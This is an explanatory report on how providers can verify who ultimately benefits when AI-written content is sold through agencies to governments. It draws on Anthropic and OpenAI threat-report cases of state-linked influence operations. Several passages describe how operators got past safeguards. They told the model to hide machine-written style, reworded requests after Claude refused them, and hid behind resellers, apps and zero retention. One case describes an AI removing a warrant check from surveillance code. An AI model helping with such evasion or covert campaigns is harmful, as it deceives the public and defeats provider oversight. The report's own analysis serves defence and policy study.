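# Verifying end use when AI services are resold through content agencies to states

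## How does an AI service reach a state through a content agency?

Governments pay outside firms to write, design and place much of what they tell the public, such as road-safety posters and tourism films. A content agency is any firm that makes or places content for paying clients, such as an advertising agency, a public relations consultancy or a social media company. The state client is the government behind an order, or a body acting for it, and it may pay the agency directly or through an intermediary. Agencies now do part of this work with AI models that they rent from model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Providers see the agency's account, or sometimes only an intermediary's, and often cannot tell that a state is paying for the content.

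End-use verification means checking who ultimately benefits from a product or service and what they use it for. The arms trade has practised it for decades, and model providers also have reason to care about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reviews abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, covers nine influence operations, meaning efforts to sway public opinion or politics that hide who is behind them. In two of them, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its normal business. According to the review, hiring such a firm gives the real client plausible deniability.

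### The chain

The chain runs from provider to reseller to agency to state client to audience. The provider runs the model and sells API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model without a chat page. A reseller sells access to a model that another company built. Some resellers are large cloud platforms that offer several companies' models alongside storage and computing. Others make apps, such as a tool for scheduling social media posts that has a button for sending requests to another company's model. The agency's staff write the requests, known as prompts, then select and edit the output and either give it to the client or publish it on the client's behalf.

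| Party | Part in the chain | What it normally knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the model and sells access | Its direct customer, and the prompts that pass through its own systems |
| Reseller | Sells access to another company's model | The agency's account and payment details |
| Content agency | Prompts the model, edits, delivers | Whoever signed its contract, and the brief |
| State client | Orders and pays | The purpose |
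| Audience | Reads, watches or listens | The name on the post |

Each party knows little beyond the parties it deals with directly, and real chains have extra links, such as a government-paid consultancy that hires the agency or a freelancer who types the agency's prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In another case, Anthropic traced about seventy fabricated news sites to a French digital advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had ordered the articles.

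An agency can also do without a provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. It then has no supplier to ask it questions. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models, although the operators in OpenAI's June 2026 cases still used ChatGPT.

### Selling access and selling output

"Resale" covers two different trades, and a rule written for one may do nothing about the other.

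In the first trade, the agency buys access to the model. A cloud platform gives the agency credentials, and the agency's software sends prompts and receives answers. If the agency then builds a writing tool on the model and gives the ministry a login, ministry staff are also using the model, two or three steps removed from the provider. The provider can write rules for all these people because they all use the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of products built on Claude, the company's model. It also forbids reselling Claude by unauthorised means. A provider can extend such rules through a flow-down clause, a contract term that a buyer must also impose on its own customers.

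In the second trade, the agency keeps its access to the model and sells only the output. For example, an employee reads the ministry's brief, works with the model for an afternoon, and emails forty finished articles with an invoice. The ministry has no login, accepts no terms, and may not know or care that a model wrote the first drafts. Under Anthropic's definition the ministry is not a user, because it never submitted an input. The agency has not resold Claude either, because it sold only the articles.

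The agency is still bound by its own duty to the provider. Anthropic forbids its users to conceal who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion or officials, or to sell deceptive campaigns as a service. An agency that does either for a ministry is in breach, regardless of what the ministry has signed. Detecting the breach is harder. A state that uses the model itself, even through someone else's tool, may leave a login, location or payment record somewhere in the chain, but one that buys only the output appears in the agency's files, where providers don't normally look.

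Some businesses sell more than finished text but less than an account with the model provider. Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company had used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and had then sold access to the platform.

### One account, two jobs

An invented case shows why prompts alone are little help in verifying end use. An agency called Harbour Lane has one account with a model provider. In March, its country's tourism ministry hires it to promote the northern coast. A copywriter pastes in the ministry's brochure and asks for sixty different informal posts, each under 240 characters and with a concrete detail. The ministry publishes them over the summer from its own social media account, under its crest.

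In May a consultancy calls with a second job. It wants sixty posts about a hospital that is two years late, in a city whose mayor opposes the government. The copywriter pastes in a newspaper article about the delay and reuses the March instructions word for word. Everything in the resulting posts is true. The consultancy publishes them from sixty accounts with invented names and borrowed photographs, presenting them as complaints from ordinary residents, and bills an office in the interior ministry. Harbour Lane may or may not know about that office.

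To the provider, each batch is sixty chatty posts ordered by a customer in good standing. The second batch is not improper in itself, since a patients' group could order the same posts and sign them. The posts about beaches could also have been deceptive if the agency had attributed them to sixty invented holidaymakers. The deception lies in the accounts and signatures, which people add after the model has written the posts.

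Arms exporters use the term diversion when authorised goods pass to a recipient or a use that nobody authorised. Harbour Lane's second job resembles diversion, except that the account still has the same holder and only its purpose has changed.

Something similar happened in Kenya, where Anthropic found an operator who produced political posts in batches of exactly fifty and used the same template, verbatim, to market retail brands. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. The operator explicitly told the model to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment. A provider can search for instructions like that, but Harbour Lane's copywriter never wrote one.

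### Lawful state communication and influence operations

The same government paid for both of Harbour Lane's jobs, so the client's identity does not distinguish them. States may communicate with the public and hire help to do it. A vaccination notice from a health ministry, an opinion article signed by an ambassador and a one-sided film that credits the government are all state communication, and so are the tourism posts. The hospital posts amount to an influence operation because their readers mistake a government's message for their neighbours' opinion.

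Accuracy does not distinguish open government messaging from covert campaigns either. A government can lie under its own name, in which case readers at least know whom to distrust, and a covert campaign can use accurate material. In one campaign that OpenAI exposed, the operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, and the posts ran alongside links to legitimate news stories on the subject. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) defines influence operations somewhat more broadly, to include coordinated manipulation through fabricated content as well as through fake personas and deceptive amplification. Some openly signed falsehoods might count under that definition. For finding a hidden client, the test that matters is the narrower one of whether the campaign hides who is behind it.

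A campaign can be lawful without being open, because hiding a sponsor is illegal in some countries and for some kinds of campaign but legal elsewhere. Disclosure can also be partial. A "sponsored" tag, for example, shows that somebody paid but not that it was a ministry. A provider's terms can forbid what local law allows. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a single section on deceptive campaigns, bringing together rules that had been spread across several parts of its policy. The section has been in force since 12 November and covers both political and commercial campaigns, which matters for agencies because they do both kinds of work. Anthropic bars no industry as such and leaves room for contracts with government customers, so a public relations firm does not break its rules merely by having a state client.

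OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit using its services to produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, even if the sender signs every message. Anthropic, by contrast, treats writing campaign content as a legitimate request. If the mayor in the invented case is standing for re-election, an OpenAI reviewer could decide from the text of the hospital posts alone whether they imply a vote against the mayor. An Anthropic reviewer would need to know who published the posts and under what name. OpenAI's test is easier to apply, but it also stops honest campaigners who sign their work. OpenAI separately bans fake comments and other astroturfing (the manufacture of apparent grassroots support), and its reviewers can't detect that from the text alone either.

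### What a provider may want to know

A provider looking at Harbour Lane's account may want to know who the client is, what the content is for, and whether the audience learns who is behind it.

The standard way to answer the first question is a know-your-customer check, in which a seller verifies a customer's identity, ownership and business before or during a sale. A check on Harbour Lane would find a genuine registered company with a real office and tax number. To identify the client, the seller would also have to see the agency's contracts, and the contract for the hospital job names only a consultancy.

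The purpose is sometimes visible in what people type. They paste briefs, strategy papers and reports to their superiors into the model, and OpenAI learned a good deal from operators who had asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports that set out their objectives. But this depends on the customer being careless. An agency can leave the purpose out of its prompts, as Harbour Lane did unintentionally, or give a false one.

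Whether the audience knows who the sponsor is depends on the published post, and the model provider does not publish it. Anthropic says that it may catch an operation while people are still building it, earlier than a social network could, but that it cannot see the operation once it is live. After that, it relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and press reports.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A provider that learns that a ministry is behind Harbour Lane still cannot tell the beach posts from the hospital posts. A provider that discovers disguised posts can close the account without learning who ordered them, as Anthropic did with the French agency. That was enough to enforce the company's rules, but it left any client free to hire another agency, which is the best reason for also wanting the client's name. Another reason arises when a provider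 refuses service to a whole country. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but blocking connections from there does not stop a client in China from buying finished text from an agency abroad.

### Undisclosed to whom?

An "undisclosed" state client may be unknown to the AI provider, the public, or both. In the tourism job, Harbour Lane never mentioned the ministry to the model's provider, but everyone who reads the posts sees the crest. The reverse can happen when a ministry opens an account in its own name and uses it to write letters from invented citizens. The provider then knows its customer, but the readers are deceived. In the hospital job, neither the provider nor the public knows about the state client.

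Whether the provider knows the client's name and whether readers know who is behind the text are separate questions, and confusing them leads to mistakes in both directions. A provider that treated every unnamed client as a covert operation would catch ordinary agency work, where clients often want confidentiality for commercial reasons, such as a campaign they have not yet announced. A provider that only collected clients' names would be better informed, but residents reading an article about their hospital would still not know who was behind it.

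Two older schemes for exposing a hidden client also differ in whom they inform. In the arms trade, an end-user certificate is a signed statement that names the final recipient of exported weapons and usually limits how that recipient may use them or pass them on. It goes to the supplier, or to the authority that licenses the export, and need not be made public. Foreign-agent disclosure law puts the duty on the intermediary. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires certain agents of a foreign principal (a foreign government, party, company or person) to register and disclose their work. Those filings show the public who is paying, but a model provider learns of the client from them only if it checks.

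## What have AI providers found when agencies worked for states?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, and several of those accounts belonged to firms or freelancers who made political content for someone else. These reports supply much of the public evidence on agencies that use AI for states, but each company investigated its own customers, chose which cases to publish and wrote its own reports. Anthropic says it picked its September 2026 cases for being notable and novel, so they are not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had stopped and reported since February 2024, but that total mixes influence operations with scams and hacking. Neither company says how many agencies it serves, and neither can know how many operations it missed, so the cases cannot be used to estimate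 how often agencies work secretly for states or what share of such work providers catch.

Anthropic described nine influence operations and named the state behind four of them: Russia twice, Iran, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Two more promoted opposition movements, one in Bangladesh and one in exile from Iran. The other three involved commercial operators, and Anthropic didn't name a client for any of them. Three cases are few, but this difference fits the reason for hiring an agency, which is that the account belongs to the agency.

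### State client identified

Anthropic's clearest account of state direction concerns a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, a transnational Islamist movement. A single operator ran it through Claude, using an instruction file that set the same goal across hundreds of sessions, which was to dismantle the movement worldwide. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. A front organisation, which copied the identity of a real Swiss one, published human-rights reports that the state had written. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and drafted testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the UAE.

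Anthropic linked the campaign to UAE government officials with high confidence, and the operator's file listed senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic does not say whether the operator was an official, a contractor or an agency employee, so it is unclear whether a firm acted as an intermediary. Its account of the testimony is also inconsistent. In a summary of trends, Anthropic counts the testimony as delivered in a live session of the Council, but in its description of the case, it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

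In the Central African Republic, the state worked through a known influence organisation. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who produced daily material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo, and coordinated with Russian state media. The operator told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French points into the stories and to avoid stylistic habits that mark text as machine-written. Claude also recommended which staff to keep and drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

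Anthropic assessed that this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. It also called the radio operation state-directed. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reportedly took control of Politology in late 2023. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) summarises an investigation in which reporters from the journalism network Forbidden Stories used leaked files to document the takeover. The reporters also named two Russian companies that allegedly concealed the SVR's part in funding Politology. If they are right, a funding company and an influence organisation stood between the SVR and the person typing prompts in Bangui.

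In other cases the operators worked for the state body itself or supplied it directly. Three Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for named propaganda institutions, and four others supplied content to Russian state media. One of those four, a contractor, wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español and also supplied a Telegram channel that appeared independent. Anthropic matched some of the four operators' output to what the outlets published, which is possible only when the client publishes under its own name.

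A custom-built product can also reveal its buyer. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes dossiers on phone numbers. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's design work on Claude but did little to stop the project, because the intelligence service was already running the platform on its own machines with a locally installed model.

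### State client suspected

OpenAI's June 2026 case comes closest to the full chain of provider, agency and state. The social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients likely ran the accounts. OpenAI named neither the company nor its clients. The team wrote posts about American electricity bills and targeted Chinese critics abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write them. The team also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students and mothers, and drafted messages to a YouTuber encouraging a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy.

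OpenAI describes the team's internal reports in some detail. One report about Facebook recommended personas that seemed trustworthy and had a daily life, paid advertising alongside ordinary posts, and spare accounts in case the platform closed the first ones. OpenAI does not give its evidence that the clients were provincial governments. It also has a stake in the debate the campaign tried to influence, because its business depends on data centres. The finding may still be right, but readers have to take the link to the provinces largely on trust.

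Anthropic has attributed two cases of surveillance work for China to contractors, with different levels of confidence. It has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran an operation to monitor public opinion. The operation used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings in an official format, some of which recommended measures that only a government could take. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator who tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor rather than a state security office. That operator had also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to government bureaus.

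A contractor writes briefings and bids for the client, so the format and vocabulary of these documents point to the client. Social media posts are for the public, so they lack these clues.

Similar clues appeared in the work of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose operator, working for S2T or on its behalf, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The operator then produced briefings in formal Arabic that broke down public sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-arguments. Anthropic says only that the customers were likely Arabic speakers in the Gulf, but the briefings' official style makes a government the most likely reader.

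The S2T case has better outside support than most. In 2023 Forbidden Stories used a company brochure from leaked Colombian military files to describe an S2T surveillance product, and the capabilities in the brochure closely matched what Anthropic saw. The operator had begun building a stock of more than 255 fake social media identities, some posing as supporters of the Iranian government and others as its opponents.

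OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in which the staff of the front organisation did not know whom they worked for. Operators in Russia set up the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Lautman, they used an invented person, Mia Clark, to hire, pay and direct researchers, and the center published more than 60 articles. OpenAI named the campaign Dark Clark after her. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company's conclusion that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They worked in good faith, and much of their research was original and done without AI. If interviewed about their client, they would have given honest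 but wrong answers.

The same operators forged documents to look like leaks and wrote scripts for fake audio recordings. Posing as education officials in Lima, they told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state.

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific organisation, though it saw signs of a link to Politology. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, and claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Those claims are weak evidence, because OpenAI also found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had no part in, as Lautman notes.

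### Client unknown

LKM Company, the French agency behind the seventy fabricated news sites, published at least 8,913 articles on them in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted the articles. LKM used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite the work of real journalists, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic took this as a sign that the firm supported whichever side was paying.

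The only clue to who the customers were is a set of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo. They mostly took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on its tensions with Rwanda, and most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the country. Anthropic saw signs that at least one customer may have had an interest in that conflict, but it found no evidence that any government directed the work. A mining company or a political party could want the same coverage. The Congolese articles make up less than 4 per cent of the total, and there is no suggestion of who paid for the rest.

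The likely beneficiary is easier to identify in the Malaysian case. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a platform that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site. The platform used census data and voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in each of the 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account.

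That request does not show that the prime minister's office was a client. BBS was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that BBS won it. The views could have been a service to a paying customer or a demonstration for a prospective one. The fake news site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed. This gave those governments an outlet, but Anthropic does not report that either of them paid for it.

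It is similarly unclear who, if anyone, commissioned the Kenyan marketer who used one template to promote retail brands and politics. Many of the political posts praised the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others predicted that the opposition coalition would collapse before the 2027 election. Anthropic considers it plausible that the operator was aligned with the ruling coalition, but it identified neither the operator nor any organisation behind the posts. It adds that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message. A party, the minister's admirers or the minister's own office could have ordered the same posts.

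OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes an earlier case that differs from the usual arrangement because the firms were themselves fronts. A small group of accounts wrote in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours, on behalf of a supposed news outlet, a media company and a geopolitical consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. The operators offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy and translated offers to pay for classified documents. In their own messages, they described the three entities as fronts for collecting intelligence. The interest in classified documents suggests that a government was involved, but OpenAI named none.

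Sometimes a contractor's name appears in public while its client stays hidden. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, likely of Chinese origin, that generated long articles in Spanish for Latin American news sites. Almost all the sites credited the articles to an individual, and some linked that person to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) adds that some sites ran the articles as sponsored content. A careful reader could have learned that an article was paid for, and perhaps which company placed it, but not whose instructions the company was following.

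### How the operations came to light

Some of these operations came to light because of outside researchers. INPACT, the research group behind the All Eyes on Wagner project, tipped off Anthropic about the radio operation in Bangui and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. According to Lautman, INPACT also reported in July 2026 that Politology had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude, based on subscription invoices tied to the man coordinating activities in the Central African Republic.

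Rival providers also share leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI shared a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier ban. Anthropic's first threat report described a commercial network that sold influence as a service. In 2025, OpenAI recognised the network as an actor it had banned the year before, in a case called A2Z, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the match. The actor had evidently stayed in business after OpenAI's ban, and only a comparison of the two providers' files showed that it was the same customer.

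Investigators identified other operations from their behaviour. LKM's sites looked like separate newsrooms, but on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators tie them all to one operator's account. Anthropic found the Malaysian platform and the Russian state-media accounts through its own detection systems. This kind of evidence is useful for showing that supposedly independent accounts have one operator. It provides little information about who pays the operator, which is why LKM has been publicly named but its customers have not.

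Because many individual requests look innocent, OpenAI studies patterns in an account's activity over time. Refusals did not stop determined operators. Claude refused some of the Malaysian operators' requests, including after it recognised one document as material for political defamation, but they negotiated milder wording and kept building.

Most of what providers learned about clients came from the operators' own words, though even candid operators did not always reveal who they worked for. The Iranian operators hid their location but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles, and they put official branding on their documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Dark Clark accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but OpenAI never learned who those superiors were.

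A provider can also connect parts of a campaign that look unrelated from outside. In the Sponsored Discontent case, the same accounts generated both short English comments on X and the Spanish articles. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told Axios that his team could not have connected the two without seeing how the operators used AI.

Providers identify clients mainly when operators write about them. The published cases that name a state therefore probably overrepresent careless operators and people inside state institutions, who had reason to mention their employer because their documents were for its use. Professional agencies with discreet clients are probably underrepresented, or appear only as firms with unknown customers.

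Only some of the cases have outside confirmation. Besides INPACT's work in Bangui and the S2T brochure, KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* describes an early example. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta both reported disrupting a campaign that they traced to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. A model provider and a social network see different parts of an operation, so their agreement on the firm is stronger evidence than either finding alone.

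### How far the content travelled

Both companies usually rate reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure published by the Brookings Institution. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution and public exposure.

| Operation | State client | Breakout category | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer | Unknown | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
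| LKM Company | Unknown | Two | Its own sites and X accounts |
| BBS Bilisim | Unknown | Two | Several platforms, no real communities reached |
| VAGue Focus | Unknown | Two (low end) | Several platforms, few signs of real sharing |
| UAE campaign | Identified | Three | Several social media platforms |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Identified | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets |
| Dark Clark | Suspected | Five | Established media, fact-checks and official denials |
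| Chinese provincial contractor | Suspected | None given | Posts on X, no evidence of wider spread |
| S2T | Suspected | None given | Pilot stage, no use on real targets found |

Operations that relied on fake accounts mostly failed to find readers, while those that placed stories in real news outlets did much better. OpenAI compared the campaigns that the Dark Clark operators had described in their reports and, according to NPR, found that placing false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than posting from fake accounts. One of the stories from Peru drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had reported disrupting. Anthropic also saw the widest genuine reach when state media distributed the content. This suggests that an agency with newspaper contacts and a budget for sponsored articles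 is a more effective intermediary than one with many fake accounts.

Wide reach may help explain why some operations in the table were traced to a state, since an operation that reaches a real audience attracts journalists and researchers, who may then identify the state behind it. The table therefore doesn't show that states get better results when they don't hide behind commercial firms. The ratings also come from companies that lose track of the content once it leaves their platforms.

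A low rating also does not mean that a provider acted quickly. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's operation early, before the network could build an audience. However, LKM had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's review covers only disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had months to publish its 8,913 articles. By the time the account closed, Claude had done most of the work that a customer would have paid for.

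The operators' own figures are no more reliable. Anthropic could not verify the millions of views that BBS's control panels recorded for a senior Malaysian official. The supposed news outlet in the VAGue Focus case had 17,000 followers on X, but its account was created in 2014, stopped posting after three days and returned under a new name in 2024, a history that OpenAI regards as typical of a compromised account. The Dark Clark operators exaggerated their successes in reports to their superiors. A state that hires such operators may be paying for results it did not get, and a provider learns more from their reports about what the client wanted than about what the campaign achieved.

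## What do providers check now, and where does a reseller block their view?

Providers check the customer who opens the account, but their published terms barely cover that customer's own clients. Most of the companies that can stand between a provider and the person typing the prompt reduce what the provider can see.

### What a customer must state or prove

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires business customers to keep their account, billing and contact details accurate. It prohibits them from sharing logins, leasing their accounts, or trading API keys, the codes that identify an account to the service.

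According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may verify customers before giving them access to particular products or models. A business must provide its legal name as it appears in official records, its address, and a description of its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. On request, it must also provide a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may check this information against public registers and screen the business for risk. Individuals may have to show a physical government ID and take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to open many accounts on behalf of others.

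A customer that OpenAI turns down keeps the access it already had. That is reasonable if the aim is to guard the newest models, but writing sixty short posts about a delayed hospital doesn't require the newest model. Harbour Lane, the fictional agency, could probably do the job without verification, which it would pass anyway.

Anthropic checks the identity of consumers by having them send an ID and a selfie to a contractor, Persona, whose records the company can consult, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that users can still be banned after verification for reasons that include opening an account from an unsupported location. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* points out that the 2026 policy behind these checks does not cover Team, Enterprise and API customers, so agencies mostly fall outside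 them. Separately, Anthropic says it can demand proof of identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail to provide it. A customer who raises no suspicion may never face this check.

Country limits are stricter on paper. OpenAI forbids customers and their end users to use its services, or offer access to them, outside its supported countries. Anthropic has a similar list and also restricts customers by ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a region Anthropic does not serve, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran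 and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

The ownership rule depends on who owns the customer. A Lisbon advertising agency that belongs to a Beijing company fails, but an independent one that earns most of its income from a Beijing ministry passes.

Customers also accept bans on certain uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit lobbying and election interference as well as campaigning. The lobbying ban matters to agencies with foreign clients because a letter to legislators on a ministry's behalf could break it, even if the ministry signed the letter. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* forbids customers to use agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, to automate influence operations or run multiple accounts to evade detection. Customers agree to these bans when they accept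 the terms, without having to provide any evidence.

### Does any provider ask for the client's name?

Neither OpenAI's services agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms require an agency to name its clients, though a few clauses come close to doing so.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, "including to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". Anthropic could use this clause to ask Harbour Lane who ordered the hospital posts, and a refusal would arguably be grounds for suspending the account. But Anthropic would need a reason to ask. Harbour Lane could reply that its contracts are confidential, and the terms leave open whether a request for a client list is "reasonable".

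OpenAI's question about activities or intended use is easier to satisfy, because "social media marketing" would be a truthful answer for both the tourism job and the hospital job.

Under the terms OpenAI published in December 2025 for people who build apps that run inside ChatGPT, anyone who builds an app for another organisation accepts the terms on that organisation's behalf and confirms they have the authority to do so. This could help OpenAI in a dispute with the client, but it doesn't tell OpenAI who the client is.

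The clause that reaches furthest is OpenAI's trade restriction, which forbids customers to use its services "in or for the benefit of" countries under a US embargo. An agency that writes articles for an embargoed government breaks this rule even if the government never uses the model, because the government still benefits. Anthropic's narrower equivalent bars customers from exporting the service, or providing access to it, where the law prohibits that. An agency that emails finished articles does not provide access to the service.

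OpenAI's wording shows that a provider can write a rule about who benefits from a text as well as who uses the model. The practical effect is small, though, because few governments are under embargo, and the embargo rule would not cover any of the state clients in Kenya, Malaysia or the Gulf that investigators have wondered about. The agency also checks its own compliance. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated record of changes to company terms, includes a version dated 1 January 2026 that still makes the customer solely responsible for complying with trade law.

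The 2025 agreement also requires customers to meet "know your customer" duties for their end users, but only where a law already imposes those duties. OpenAI defines an end user as someone who works under the customer's account or uses the customer's app, so a ministry that buys finished articles is not an end user.

### One request, three routes

Suppose Harbour Lane's copywriter pastes in the newspaper article about the hospital and asks for sixty posts. The request can go through the agency's own API account, a cloud platform, or someone else's app.

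| | Direct API account | Cloud platform | App built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the agency's identity | Provider | Platform, mainly | App company |
| Can read the prompts | Provider | Platform, and the provider if the platform passes them on | App company and provider |
| Monitors for abuse | Provider | Platform, with the provider's role depending on what it receives | Provider for the whole app, app company for each user |
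| Can cut off access | Provider | Platform directly, provider through its contracts | App company for one user, provider for the whole app |

A provider sees the most when the customer has a direct account. OpenAI may use a business customer's prompts and answers to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. Either company would have the article, the copywriter's instructions and Harbour Lane's name in the same place, but it still would not see the consultancy or the interior ministry.

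The record is also temporary. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within thirty days of the agreement ending, unless the law or the customer requires it to keep the material longer. It may also keep content that broke its rules. Journalists often expose a campaign long after it ran. If Harbour Lane had closed its account six months earlier, OpenAI could probably search only the content it had already identified as abuse.

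An agency that already stores its files on a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's can add a model to the same bill, but the model's developer remains part of the contract. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer who used Claude also entered into an agreement with Anthropic. For Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) limited cloud customers and their users to the countries Anthropic supports.

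Even when the developer's terms apply to an agency that buys through a cloud platform, the platform opens the account, sends the bills and receives the request. The developer learns of the hospital prompt only if its arrangement with the platform allows it. If an agency used a direct account for copy about beaches and a cloud account for copy about hospitals, neither company would see that one copywriter had used the same instructions for both, which is the kind of pattern investigators look for.

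**App.** Harbour Lane might instead pay for a social media scheduling tool with a button that drafts posts. The tool's maker has a contract with the AI provider, but subscribers such as Harbour Lane do not. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, states that its agreement creates no direct contract with its customers' end users and makes the customer responsible for each of them. OpenAI likewise holds its customer responsible for everything people do through the customer's app.

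The provider can read the hospital request, but it arrives in the tool's account among the requests of every other subscriber. Unless the tool attaches a label to each user, the provider cannot tell that the same subscriber wrote sixty chatty posts about beaches in March. OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer does not act, but this power covers only accounts under the customer's OpenAI account. The subscriber list of an outside tool belongs to the tool's maker. If the maker won't cooperate, the provider can only suspend the whole tool, which also cuts off its honest subscribers.

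A dating-app fraud shows how little a provider can learn from prompts on this route. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic found that the studio's standing instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play and that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. In its advertising, which the provider wasn't monitoring, the studio told users that they were talking to real people.

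In some of Anthropic's cases, users did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One user, whom Anthropic assessed as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, passed on requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a city police force. Anthropic could learn from the prompts that the work was for a state, even though the customer details were unreliable and the fake accounts carrying Moonshot's traffic appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan. Requests for political posts tend to present the opposite problem, because the customer may be real but the prompts uninformative about end use.

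### Zero retention and private deployment

Some customers use a model under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts or answers after it responds. Hospitals and law firms have reason to want this because they handle confidential information. Automatic filters can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider cannot later read what the customer asked for.

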